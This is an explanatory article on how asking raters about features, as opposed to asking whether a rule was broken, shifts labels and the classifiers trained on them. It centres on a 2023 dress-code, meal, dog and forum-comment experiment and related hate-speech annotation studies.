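# Asking Raters About Features or About Rule Violations: How the Question Changes the Label

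## Two ways to ask a rater whether a rule was broken

Many AI systems learn to judge from labels, which are short verdicts that people attach to examples, such as "this comment is abusive" or "this reply is better than that one." A person who supplies labels, usually for pay, is a *rater* (also called an annotator or labeler). When a label should record whether something breaks a rule, the task's designer can ask raters which features the item has and use a fixed formula to turn their answers into a verdict, or can have raters read the rule and give the verdict themselves. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that asking about features yields more violations than asking directly whether the rule was broken.

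Take a photograph of a woman in a plain sleeveless top and a skirt that ends a little above the knee. Her office has a dress code with three bans: high skin exposure; text, graphics or images on clothing; and short shorts or short skirts. (The photograph is made up. The code is one that Balagopalan and colleagues wrote for their experiment.)

Under the first procedure, a rater looks at the photograph and answers three yes/no questions. Does the outfit show high skin exposure? Does it carry text, graphics or images? Does it include short shorts or a short skirt? Nobody mentions a dress code. Software then applies an *if-then rule*: if any answer is yes, the outfit is a violation. If the rater answers no, no and yes, the outfit is labeled a violation, although the rater never said it was one and may not have known that anyone would draw that conclusion.

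Under the second procedure, the rater reads the dress code, looks at the same photograph and judges whether the outfit violates the code. In the 2023 experiment, the rater made this judgment first and then marked which of the three features justified it.

Balagopalan and colleagues call the first approach descriptive and the second normative, meaning that the answer concerns what the rule allows. From here on, a *descriptive question* asks whether an item has a stated feature, and a *descriptive label* is the verdict we get by applying the if-then rule to the answers. A *normative question* asks whether the item violates a stated rule, and a *normative label* is the rater's direct reply.

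"Logically, we would expect these two procedures to produce the same result," Balagopalan and colleagues write. The code contains only the three features, so an outfit violates it exactly when at least one of them is present. A rater who knows the code should therefore say "violation" if they think the skirt is short or find either of the other features, and "no violation" otherwise. The vagueness of "short" doesn't obviously change this. Some people will call this skirt short and others won't, but if two large groups of raters come from the same pool, about the same share of each group should find it short, and the shares of violation verdicts should match as well. This reasoning assumes that a rater's personal cutoff for "short" stays the same when it determines a verdict.

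### Why developers like feature questions

Mostly because the answers already exist. Chen, Gallagher and Girod, in *Describing Clothing by Semantic Attributes* (2012), gathered 1,856 photographs of clothed people, mostly pedestrians, and had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, label them for 26 attributes. Skin exposure was one and graphics another. The uses they had in mind were things like shopping recommendations and recognizing the same person across a set of event photos. But a company with a dress code to enforce would find something close to two of its three features sitting there, ready for an if-then rule. (Balagopalan and colleagues took some of their dress-code photographs from this very dataset, though they collected new labels.)

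Feature answers also remain usable when the policy changes. If the office decides to allow printed T-shirts, someone deletes one condition and recomputes every verdict. Normative labels would be out of date, since the raters judged under the old dress code. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, give this kind of reason for a feature-based design at OpenAI. They broke a policy on chatbot replies into yes/no statements, such as whether the reply contains a short apology, had a language model grade each statement, and wrote rules for which combinations were desirable. They also observed that language models classify more accurately when given a single specific task than when asked to rate a reply against a long policy.

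Asking about features may save a little time and money even when the labels are new. Balagopalan and colleagues noticed that the normative task took raters longer, and they paid slightly more for it, though it had four questions and the descriptive task had three.

Feature labels can seem more neutral than direct verdicts. A University of Toronto article on the 2023 experiment says they appeal to people who want a fair system, because raters only report what is in the picture and their prejudices about who deserves punishment seem to stay out of it. Balagopalan and colleagues think this is a "false promise of objectivity". Direct verdicts have a similar problem. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* says that systems that learn from human verdicts can put a "veneer of objective assessment" on what is still somebody's subjective judgment.

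The chapter also gives an example of how an if-then rule can lose relevant information. An automated system assessed sick people's eligibility for a state-provided caregiver, and one field on its form asked about foot problems. An assessor entered that an amputee had none. This answer was true, but any formula that relied on it alone would give the wrong result. An assessor asked "does this person need a caregiver?" could hardly have missed that the amputation mattered.

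### From labels to a trained model

A *classifier* is a model that sorts items into categories, here "violation" and "no violation". It outputs a probability of violation for each photograph, and a training program compares that probability with the label. For an item labeled "violation", the program usually assigns a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the model's probability. For our photograph, the penalty is about 1.20 if p is 0.3 and about 0.11 if p is 0.9. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty over thousands of examples, and the model then classifies photographs that no rater has labeled.

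Raters disagree, so someone has to decide what "the label" is. If 20 raters judge the photograph and 9 say "violation", the *label proportion* is 9/20, or 0.45, and the *majority label* is "no violation". A developer can also set a different threshold. A strict office that acts whenever a quarter of raters object would count this outfit as a violation. A second photograph with 1 objection out of 20 gets the same majority label as the first, although raters disagreed much more about the first. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) warn that this sort of aggregation can hide informative disagreement and discard minority views.

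Some datasets drop the hard cases. Chen and colleagues had six workers label each image and accepted an answer only if at least five agreed. Of 1,856 photographs, they report 193 with high skin exposure and 1,497 with low. The other 166 have no accepted answer, presumably in large part because too few workers agreed. A dress code is likely to be hardest to apply to those photographs.

A developer can instead train the model on every individual answer, as Balagopalan and colleagues did. Our photograph then enters the training data 20 times, 9 times as a violation and 11 times as none. The output that minimizes the average penalty is 0.45, so the model learns the proportion of answers that report a violation. If changing the question raises that proportion to 0.60, the model's target rises too, and with a cutoff of one half, its classification changes from no violation to violation.

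The order in which we apply the if-then rule and take the majority can change a descriptive label, even when the raters' answers stay the same. Suppose that, of three raters, Ann ticks only "short skirt", Ben ticks only "high skin exposure", and Carla ticks nothing. If we apply the rule to each rater's answers first, two of the three produce a violation, so the majority label is "violation". If we take the majority on each feature first, no feature gets more than one vote, so the same rule gives "no violation". Balagopalan and colleagues applied the rule to each rater separately, and we use "descriptive label" in that sense when discussing their results.

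The finished classifier can make two kinds of error. It can flag an item that is acceptable according to the reference judgment (a *false positive*) or miss a violation (a *false negative*). Suppose that 30 of 100 outfits are violations according to the reference judgment, and the classifier flags 28 of them along with 12 of the 70 acceptable outfits. It has made 2 false negatives and 12 false positives, which is a false-positive rate of 12/70, or about 17%.

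The number of false positives depends on which judgments serve as the reference. If a different reference counted 10 of those 12 outfits as violations and agreed about the rest, the false positives would fall to 2 without any change to the model. Balagopalan and colleagues use normative labels as their reference, arguing that a system built to automate human judgment should reproduce the judgments people reach. That seems right for a system with that aim. Someone who thinks people apply rules too leniently would want a different reference, and would see the same disagreement as a fault in the normative labels.

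Chatbot training typically uses a slightly different kind of label, the *preference comparison*, in which a rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a *reward model* on them, then adjust the language model so that its replies earn high scores from the reward model.

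The reward model gives each reply a score, and the most common training objective, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If the reply the rater picked has score a and the other has score b, the probability of the rater's choice is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.31. If the rater had picked the lower-scoring reply, the probability would be 0.27 and the penalty 1.31, so training would adjust the scores much more. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results as 2 and 1.

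In this basic setup, the calculation uses the raters' choices but not their instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that preference data are judgments people make under particular instructions, often under time pressure, and are not ground truth like the labels in a mathematical dataset. It adds that a rater may reward a confident reply that is wrong. The reward model learns any effect the question's wording had on the raters' choices, along with everything else that influenced them.

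### Other meanings of "descriptive" and "normative"

Neighboring papers use the same or similar words for different contrasts. Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" for a paradigm in which raters give their own opinion, not one in which they list features. A rater might read "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" In their prescriptive paradigm, raters apply somebody else's standard. The question is "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", and it comes with detailed guidelines and an instruction to set personal feelings aside. Röttger and colleagues don't rank the two paradigms. A researcher who studies how beliefs about hate speech vary needs the descriptive one, while a platform that has to enforce one content policy needs the prescriptive one.

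*Prescriptive annotation* keeps its name from here on. The other paradigm becomes *opinion-seeking annotation*, to keep it apart from descriptive questions in the sense of Balagopalan and colleagues. The two contrasts cut across each other, as the dress code shows:

| | Opinion-seeking | Prescriptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Descriptive question** | Do you personally find this skirt short? | The guidelines count a skirt as short if the hem is above the kneecap. Is this skirt short? |
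| **Normative question** | Here is the dress code. In your own view, does this outfit violate it? | Here is the dress code and a manual of decided cases. Going by the manual, does this outfit violate the code? |

The placement of the hate speech prompts in this table is debatable. Balagopalan and colleagues put both in the top row because both ask for an assessment of a (subjective) fact and neither asks whether the post violates a policy. That is clearly right for "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" but less clear for the prompt about criteria. Most people know that platforms remove hate speech, so a rater could easily take "meets the criteria" to mean "should come down", which would make the question very close to a normative one.

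A third contrast, between predicting what will happen and deciding what to do, comes from work on algorithms in courts and banks. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) discuss COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for criminal courts, and distinguish the prediction question "Will this defendant fail to appear in court or be re-arrested within two years?" from the decision question "Should the judge release this defendant before trial?" They argue that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, partly because the decision can alter the outcome. For example, setting a higher bail amount because of a predicted risk of reoffending can make reoffending more likely. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) treat prediction and decision as separate functions that often belong to different people. A bank's model may estimate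 the chance that an applicant repays, but whether to lend also depends on the interest rate and the bank's business strategy.

The contrast between predicting an outcome and deciding what to do about it is different from the contrast between features and violations, although both involve a factual input and a judgment based on it. MIT News' *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations* (2023) comes close to merging the two when it suggests, from the rater experiment, that a descriptive model of reoffending may judge more strictly than a human would and so lead to higher bail or longer sentences. That is a large leap from the experiment. We eventually find out whether a defendant appears in court, but no later event will settle whether a skirt was short. A model that learns from arrest records has its own problems, partly because police don't observe every crime,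 but its labels don't come from raters who answered a feature question without knowing the rule. The words *prediction* and *decision* are enough to describe these cases.

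## The 2023 experiment on facts and rule violations

While gathering data for a project on how a machine-learning model can justify its predictions, Balagopalan and colleagues noticed that people sometimes labeled the same item differently when asked about a rule instead of a feature. According to MIT News, this surprised them enough to run a separate study. They collected the labels in stages between May 2020 and July 2022.

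### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four codes, including the dress code, all with three features and the same if-then rule. Besides the descriptive and normative groups, each setting had a third group of raters, who answered the same feature questions as the descriptive group but also learned roughly what the answers were for. Balagopalan and colleagues call this condition *descriptive-with-context*.

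| Setting | Features that break the code | What raters in the context condition learned |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or short skirt | The question is whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruits and vegetables | The question is whether the meal is healthy and wholesome |
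| Apartment dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | The question is whether the dog would fit in a small indoor space |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | The question is whether the text is respectful |

The researchers chose the features by surveying real dress codes, school meal policies, building pet rules and forum guidelines. They left out anything that would require a rater to guess a person's intentions or have special training. The dress code therefore omits "sexually provocative", and the meal code includes sugar but not allergens. They kept vague features, such as "large" for a dog, because they expected raters to disagree about them.

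Each setting had 2,000 items, nearly all from existing collections of photographs or, for the forum, from CivilComments, a widely used set of online comments. The researchers looked through a large random sample from each collection and kept items in which at least one of the three features could arguably be present. This makes sense for an experiment, because researchers would learn little about how people apply a ban on short skirts from a photograph of a man in a suit and long trousers. But it also means the items are not typical of an ordinary day in an office or on a forum.

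Twenty raters labeled each item in each condition, giving 40,000 judgments per condition in each setting and 480,000 in all. Many popular datasets have only a handful of labels per item. Three raters would be too few to detect a shift from 45% to 60% in the share who see a violation in any single photograph.

The raters were 3,373 Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States or Canada and had approval ratings above 98% for earlier work. The researchers included attention checks and reassigned the task when a rater failed one. They paid about $23,800 for the labels, or roughly five cents per judgment. They aimed to pay at least $12 an hour, so they must have expected a typical judgment to take no more than about 15 seconds, which makes these labels quick impressions, like most commercial labels.

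Each participant could work in only one condition per setting. The experiment therefore compares different people, and nobody could notice the change of question and adjust their answers to be consistent. People could take part in more than one setting, which is probably why the sizes of the 12 groups add up to 3,929, more than the number of participants.

### How far the labels moved

For every item, Balagopalan and colleagues computed the percentage of the 20 descriptive raters whose answers implied a violation and the percentage of the 20 normative raters who said there was one. Suppose one outfit gets 60% from the descriptive raters and 40% from the normative raters, while another gets 30% and 40%. Subtracting the normative percentage from the descriptive one gives gaps of +20 and −10 points. The average gap is 15 points if we ignore the signs (the *mean absolute difference*) and +5 points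 if we keep them (the *mean difference*). The sign of the mean difference shows which question produced more violations.

The mean absolute difference was about 10 points for clothing and comments and about 20 points for meals and dogs. (MIT News reports 8 for clothing.) These figures overstate the effect, because chance alone produces gaps between small groups. If two groups of 20 people from the same pool answer the same question, their percentages will differ by an average of about 12.5 points when half of the pool would say yes, and by 7 to 8 points when a tenth would. A mean absolute difference of 10 points could therefore arise even if the wording had no effect.

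The mean difference is more informative, since gaps in opposite directions cancel over 2,000 items. It was less than 8 points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. In all four settings, the descriptive questions produced more violation labels. For a typical meal or dog, they added three or four "violation" judgments per 20 raters, a large effect for a change of question that nominally leaves the rule the same.

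The researchers used two tests to check whether chance could explain the shift. The Kruskal–Wallis test ranks all 4,000 percentages from a setting together and compares the average rank of the descriptive percentages with that of the normative ones. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test pairs the two percentages for each item, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the differences in one direction have a larger share of the total rank than those in the other. Both tests gave P values below 0.0001 in every setting. If the question made no difference, a result at least this extreme would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

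That probability makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because these tests treat the 2,000 items as independent. Each rater judged many items, on average between about 67 and 166 depending on the group, and a strict rater raises the percentages for every item they see. The comparison is therefore effectively between two groups of a few hundred people. If raters' personal rates of calling violations had a standard deviation of 20 points, two groups of 250 raters would typically differ by about 2 points by chance, or more if a few people judged a large share of the items. A gap of 15 to 20 points is far larger than that. The gaps for clothing and comments are less clearly beyond chance, although it helps that the gaps in all four settings are in the same direction.

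Balagopalan and colleagues also compared the answers about single features, since the normative raters had marked which features justified their verdicts. Raters in the descriptive condition reported 11 of the 12 features more often. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* reports, for example, that raters were more likely to describe a text as containing negative remarks about race, religion or other personal characteristics than to say that it broke the rule against them.

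This result matters because the if-then rule could create a gap by itself. A descriptive rater answers three questions, and one yes counts as a violation. If raters click yes by mistake 3% of the time, three questions will wrongly mark about 9% of acceptable items as violations, while one question about the rule will wrongly mark 3%. These accumulated mistakes can't explain why descriptive raters reported the individual features more often than normative raters did. However, the normative raters' feature answers may partly follow from their verdicts, which complicates the comparison. They gave the verdict first, on the same screen, and someone who had just answered "no violation" would look inconsistent if they then ticked "short skirt".

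### Which items changed

An average shift of 15 points could come from small changes on every item or large changes on some, so the researchers tested each item separately with Boschloo's exact test. This test compares two counts, such as 13 violations out of 20 and 5 out of 20, and gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups had the same underlying rate. The researchers counted an item as significantly different if that probability was 0.05 or less. With 20 raters in each group and opinion close to evenly split, the gap has to reach about seven raters to count as significant, so the test misses small but real changes.

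By this standard, 37.8% of the meals (756 of 2,000) and 3.5% of the comments (70 of 2,000) received significantly different labels, with clothing and dogs in between. At a cutoff of 0.05, chance alone could produce up to 100 false positives among the comments, which is more than the 70 found, so we can't say with any confidence that the question changed the label of any particular comment. If the average shift for comments is real, it must consist mostly of small changes spread over many comments.

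In most settings, the effect of the question depended on how much raters disagreed about an item. The researchers called an item contentious if its descriptive labels showed at least 20% disagreement, meaning at least four of 20 raters were in the minority. Among contentious meals, 63.32% received significantly different labels depending on the question. We would expect this if the question mainly affects close calls. A plate of french fries contains fried food under any wording, but raters have more room to decide whether a stir-fry contains "a significant amount" of it.

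Comments again showed a different pattern. Among those that were not contentious, 4.91% received significantly different labels. The rate for all comments was 3.5%, so the rate for contentious ones must have been even lower. Perhaps some comments contained a swear word that nearly every descriptive rater ticked but some normative raters did not count as a violation. These rates are so close to the level expected by chance, however, that their order may mean little.

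Balagopalan and colleagues found the gap across a range of plausible cutoffs for turning percentages into verdicts.

They also plotted each item's normative percentage against its descriptive percentage and drew a band showing the uncertainty from having only 20 answers. If 10 of 20 raters report a violation, the underlying rate could reasonably be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Many normative percentages fell outside even this wide band, and they tended to fall below it for meals, dogs and comments. Clothing is not on that list, which fits with its small mean difference. A firm could not correct its descriptive labels by subtracting a fixed number of points from each one, because the gap varies with the item and the rule.

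### Context, wording and order

Only the normative raters knew the setting. "High skin exposure" might mean something different in an office than at a beach party. If that explains the gap between the two groups' labels, a developer can easily fix it by telling descriptive raters that the setting is an office and still asking them about features.

The descriptive-with-context condition tested this idea. For meals and dogs, the added information did not significantly change the descriptive answers (P = 0.22 for meals and P = 0.08 for dogs). The value for dogs is close to the usual cutoff, so context may have had some effect on those judgments. Even with context, the descriptive labels differed significantly from the normative ones on average in all four settings, and as many as half of the contentious items received significantly different labels.

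In the comment setting, the share of comments with significantly different feature and rule labels rose from about 4% to 10% when raters learned that the purpose was to identify respectful text. The word "respectful" may have made them look harder for disrespect. Developers who add a sentence of background to bring feature answers closer to the verdicts raters would give under the rule could end up moving them further away.

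Raters in this condition learned the general purpose of the questions, but they didn't see the code and couldn't know that a single yes would count as a violation. The result is evidence against missing information about the setting as an explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of knowing the rule from the effect of having to judge whether it was violated. Separating the two would require a fourth group that read the full code, including the if-then rule, and then answered only the feature questions.

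The word "violation" might also have affected the answers, because it sounds accusatory and people might avoid it. The researchers gave some raters a normative task that asked about "compliance" with the code instead, and found no significant difference. This check also addresses the tendency of some people to say yes to whatever a survey asks. That tendency would produce more violations when raters are asked whether an item breaks the code, and fewer when they are asked whether it complies. If it were strong among the normative raters, the two wordings should have given different results.

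The order of the questions could also have mattered, since normative raters gave a verdict before they considered the features one by one. Someone who starts with the verdict might form an overall impression and then find reasons for it. Balagopalan and colleagues tried asking about the features first and again found no significant difference in the verdicts. This suggests that a developer who wants both kinds of answer from the same person can ask about features first without shifting the verdict toward the harsher descriptive label, at least when the rater knows the rule throughout.

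Both checks used a representative subsample of the items, so they had less power than the main comparison to detect a modest effect. They make it unlikely that wording or order produced a gap of 15 to 20 points, but they could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points, which would be a fair part of the gap for clothing or comments.

None of the checks shows why the gap arises, and Balagopalan told MIT News that the team had not explicitly tested this. The paper suggests that raters may worry more about a wrong verdict than about a wrong description.

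### What the models learned

The researchers then trained pairs of classifiers, one on descriptive labels and the other on normative labels for the same items. For photographs they used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2016 already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For comments they used ALBERT, a compact language model from 2020 already trained on CivilComments. Each classifier predicted the verdict and the three features together. The researchers used about 60% of the items for training, 10% for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and 30% for the final test.

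In that final test, the researchers compared both models' predictions with normative labels. The model trained on normative labels was almost certain to do better, since a model usually does best on the kind of label it was trained on. The test shows how much accuracy a developer loses by training on one kind of label when the aim is to reproduce the other.

The descriptive models were less accurate and produced more false positives in all four settings. The loss of accuracy was larger for items on which normative raters disagreed. Balagopalan said in Scientific American that repurposed descriptive labels lead to "more rates of predicted violations" and so to harsher decisions. The comment models varied a lot between training runs, and in some comparisons their difference in accuracy was statistically significant under one test but not under another.

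A small shift in the labels can become a larger one in the predictions. For comments, the human labels differed by less than 8 points on average. In a preliminary analysis of comments that mention men, the two models' predicted violation rates differed by 13.48 points, and for comments that mention women they differed by 14.55 points. The likely reason is the cutoff. Suppose that the descriptive question raises every comment's violation percentage by 6 points. Any comment that stood between 44% and 50% now crosses the halfway line. If 14 comments in every 100 stood there, the model will flag 14 more of them, even though no percentage moved by more than 6 points. The weak result for individual comments is therefore less reassuring than it looks. (The 1-point difference between comments about men and comments about women is too small and too preliminary to support a conclusion about unequal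 treatment.)

For comparison, the researchers damaged the normative training data in other ways until the models lost as much accuracy as they did from the switch to descriptive labels. They had to either add 20 to 40% *label noise*, which usually means changing that share of the labels at random, or remove 50 to 95% of the training and validation data. Removing 95% of the 28,000 answers in those two sets leaves 1,400.

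These comparisons partly reflect how well the models tolerate damaged or missing data. Random errors tend to cancel. If 80% of raters call an item a violation and we reverse 20% of all answers at random, the expected share falls to 68%, so the majority label stays the same. Even if we reverse 40% of the answers, the expected share is 56%. A model can still learn a good deal from such labels. A network already trained on a huge number of photographs may need few new examples to perform reasonably well, so losing most of the data may reduce its performance less than one would expect. I read the comparisons as evidence that the choice of question deserves as much attention as data cleaning or data collection, not that descriptive labels are 95% useless.

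A comparison of two language models is weaker evidence for the same point. When Balagopalan and colleagues replaced ALBERT with BERT, a larger model from 2019, and kept the descriptive labels, accuracy on the comment task rose by 2.12%. When they kept ALBERT and switched to normative labels, accuracy rose by 5.54%. So better-suited labels appeared to help more than a larger model did. The larger model improved accuracy by 4.61% on the easier comments but only 0.96% on the contentious ones, where switching labels improved it by 6.42%. This would make sense if the larger model is better at reading text but cannot learn a standard of judgment that its labels don't contain.

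The evidence for this ranking is weak. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and which of the two language models did better varied with the random numbers used to start training. All of these models are also old by 2026 standards, and they learned what counts as a violation entirely from labels, without being given the text of the code. A current language model can be given a written policy before it judges anything, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages from it. But any model that learns its standard from people's answers still has the same basic problem.

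The researchers found the higher violation rates again when they applied the comment models to a similar, larger existing benchmark. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than the quirks of the 2,000 selected comments. However, the models were trained on the same two sets of labels, so this result is not a new test of how people respond to the two questions.

A developer could keep the cheap descriptive labels and raise the model's cutoff afterward. This would remove some false positives, but because the gap between descriptive and normative labels varies from item to item, it would also let through some things that normative raters call violations. According to MIT News, the team hoped to try training a model on descriptive labels and then continuing its training on a small number of normative ones. If that worked, the normative approach would be much cheaper,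 since most of the labels could come from existing datasets.

### How far the result reaches

The selection of items probably inflated the gap. The researchers looked for items that might contain a prohibited feature, and these give people more room to disagree than a random sample would. On a forum where nearly all comments are harmless, most would get the same label under either question, so the average gap would be smaller. There would still be close calls, which are the cases that lead to appeals. The reported percentages are best taken as estimates for difficult material.

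The rules were also much simpler than real ones. A school that bans short skirts will probably define "short" and perhaps make an exception for sports. Raters in the experiment had only three vague phrases and had to decide for themselves what was reasonable. A more exact rule might narrow the gap by leaving raters less to decide, or widen it if raters who see the whole policy apply exceptions that the feature questions leave out. We can't tell which from this experiment. Balagopalan and colleagues say future experiments should vary how subjective the features are.

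It is unclear why the gap for meals and dogs was about twice the gap for clothes and comments. The codes themselves may have contributed. Many food photographs show a single dish, which often has less than a full serving of fruits and vegetables, so anyone who applies that condition literally will have to reject a lot of ordinary food. A descriptive rater can easily tick the box, while a normative rater has to conclude that the food is unfit for a school. Something similar may happen with a friendly, well-groomed dog that is large. If so, part of the gap comes from rules that strike people as too broad, and a developer should expect the gap to depend heavily on how sensible the rule seems. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by writing a stricter and a looser version of the same code.

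All the raters came from Mechanical Turk. Balagopalan and colleagues note that workers there, who see many similar tasks, may vary less in their labels than a more general group would. Professional moderators, who apply the same policy every day, might also behave differently, as might lawyers, who are trained largely to connect facts to rules. MIT News reports that the team wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers.

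The researchers did not assign raters to conditions purely at random, either. They released jobs for one condition after another and blocked people who had already worked in a different condition of the same setting. For meals, most batches of 200 images went out in all three conditions within a day or two. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that timing doesn't matter, because neither the features nor the judgment depends on when somebody labels the item. That is true of the photographs, but the pool of available raters can change. If the keenest workers take the first batch, they can't work in the next condition, and the groups may end up with different habits.

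The groups in the clothing setting may have been uneven. Among the raters whose gender the researchers knew, men made up about 44% of the descriptive group and 59% of the normative group, which could affect judgments of skin exposure and short skirts. The researchers report that the condition still had a significant effect on the labels after they controlled for demographic differences, although they had demographic information for only some of the raters. They also checked that people who took part in more than one setting did not account for the main results. Uneven recruitment seems unlikely to explain a gap of 15 to 20 points for both meals and dogs, but it could plausibly have widened or narrowed the smaller gaps. The context condition for clothing deserves extra caution because the researchers did not collect those labels in the same closely timed batches.

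Of the four settings, the forum comments are the closest to chatbot output, since they are the only text. They also gave the weakest result for individual items and one of the two smallest average gaps. The 20-point figure comes from photographs of food and dogs, so it may not apply to AI-generated text. Based on the comment results, feature questions will probably make labels harsher by a few points on average, and a cutoff may enlarge this difference in a trained model. Even this is an extrapolation, because a forum comment is a few lines by a stranger, while a chatbot's reply may be a long answer to a particular request.

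No direct replication of the experiment appears to have come out by early December 2026. For now, the results can only be checked by comparing the four settings with one another, and the same team collected the data for all four on the same platform with much the same procedure.

A recent hate speech project changed from a rule-like question to feature questions, though for a different reason. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments, began with a pilot in which ten raters read written guidelines and answered a single question, whether the comment was anti-immigrant. The raters agreed very little. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.175, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After looking through the answers, the researchers concluded that raters were inconsistent in where they drew the line between criticism of immigration policy and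 hostility toward immigrants. For the main study, they recruited new raters and asked first whether the comment referred to immigrants, then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively.

This pilot shows why a developer might prefer feature questions even after reading Balagopalan and colleagues. If raters can't agree on what a rule means, their direct verdicts are a poor target for a model. But *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* changed the question as a design decision and changed the raters at the same time, so it wasn't a controlled comparison. Its if-then rule also required a comment to meet both conditions to count as anti-immigrant, whereas any one of three features was enough to violate the 2023 codes. When every condition must hold, an additional question can only remove violations, so a mistaken "no" makes the label more lenient. The harsher labels that Balagopalan and colleagues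 found came from codes in which a single "yes" was enough for a violation, and nobody has yet run their experiment with a code that requires every condition to hold.

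## Hate speech studies and surveys that change the question

People can judge at least three things about an abusive post: whether it is toxic, whether it breaks the platform's rules, and whether the platform should take it down. Suppose a forum bans personal insults and somebody calls a senator a clown. A rater may find the post rude, agree that it breaks the rule, and still want it left up, because the rule seems too strict or deletion seems too heavy a penalty. But if somebody politely posts a stranger's home address on a forum whose rules don't mention private information, most people would want the post taken down even though it breaks no rule.

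Balagopalan and colleagues compared judgments about a comment's features with judgments about whether it broke a rule, but they didn't ask what should happen to the comment. Other researchers have compared judgments about features with judgments about what should happen, or kept the question the same and changed the instructions or what else raters saw on the screen. None of them repeated the 2023 design, but their results help us judge how much of the gap it found came from asking about rules.

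### A definition that raised calls for a ban

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, came closest to asking all three questions. They searched for hashtags that people can use as insults to collect German tweets about the refugee crisis from early 2016, then put 20 of the tweets into an online survey. For each tweet, 56 participants said whether it was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

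The researchers randomly gave participants one of two versions. In the first, 25 people saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct above every tweet and used it to decide what counted as hate speech. The rule begins "You may not promote violence against or directly attack or threaten other people" and then lists characteristics such as ethnicity and religion. The other 31 people saw no definition and went by their own opinion.

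| | Twitter's rule shown | No definition | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the tweet hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% | 0.26 |
| Said Twitter should ban it | 32.6% | 17.6% | 0.01 |
| Average offensiveness (1 to 6) | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.55 |

The definition nearly doubled the calls for a ban, but it didn't make the tweets seem noticeably more offensive. If anything, it made people slightly less likely to call them hate speech.

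Participants who saw the rule gave different answers to the hate speech and ban questions in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues take this to mean that people partly adjusted their own opinion to match the definition. These participants may also have stopped giving an opinion. Someone who has just decided that a tweet falls under a rule beginning "You may not" could reasonably think that the next question, whether Twitter should ban it, has already been answered. For this group, the ban question had more or less become a question about whether the tweet broke the rule.

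Without the rule, raters called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted 17.6% banned. So in at least 22.7% of judgments, a rater called a tweet hate speech but did not want Twitter to ban it. Differences between groups of raters can't explain this gap, because the same people answered both questions about the same tweets.

The hate speech row is the nearest thing here to the 2023 comparison. One group judged whether a tweet was hate speech in the ordinary sense and the other judged whether it fell under a platform's rule. The rule produced fewer positive labels, by about 8 points, which is the direction Balagopalan and colleagues found and close to the size of their gap for forum comments. But with so few participants, a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in four. (Ross and colleagues compared one percentage per participant, so their P value avoids the independence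 problem of the 2023 tests.)

They had hoped that a definition would make the labels more reliable, but it didn't. They measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters never disagree and 0 when they disagree as much as chance would predict. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across both groups and all three questions. Content analysis usually requires at least 0.80, or about 0.66 where some uncertainty is tolerable. Even the six researchers, who knew the academic definitions, had reached only 0.38 when they labeled the full collection themselves.

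The two groups largely agreed on which tweets were worse, even though individual raters often disagreed about a particular tweet. Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that called each of the 20 tweets hate speech, and the two sets of percentages had a correlation of 0.895. A developer who needs to rank posts by severity might therefore get a similar ranking with or without the rule, as long as enough people rate each post, but the number of posts above a cutoff could still change.

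### Toxic posts that people would leave up

Twenty tweets and 31 people are weak evidence that the public tolerates hate speech it recognizes. Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) tested something similar on a much larger scale in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*. In their first study, 5,130 American adults each saw one post. Some saw an uncivil, intolerant or threatening post about LGBTQ people, billionaires, or truck drivers with Christian bumper stickers. Others saw a post that opposed the group without abusing it, or a harmless post that mentioned no group.

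Participants ranked four words (civil, uncivil, intolerant, threatening) by how well each word described the post. They also chose what a company like Facebook or Twitter should do about the post: nothing, add a warning label, show it to fewer people, remove it, or suspend the account.

Most people recognized the abuse. Only 2.5% of those who saw a threatening post ranked "civil" first, compared with 9.2% for uncivil posts and 16.5% for intolerant ones. Far fewer people wanted the posts removed. When a post told LGBTQ people that their kind wasn't welcome, about half of the participants would have left it alone, and only about 11% chose removal.

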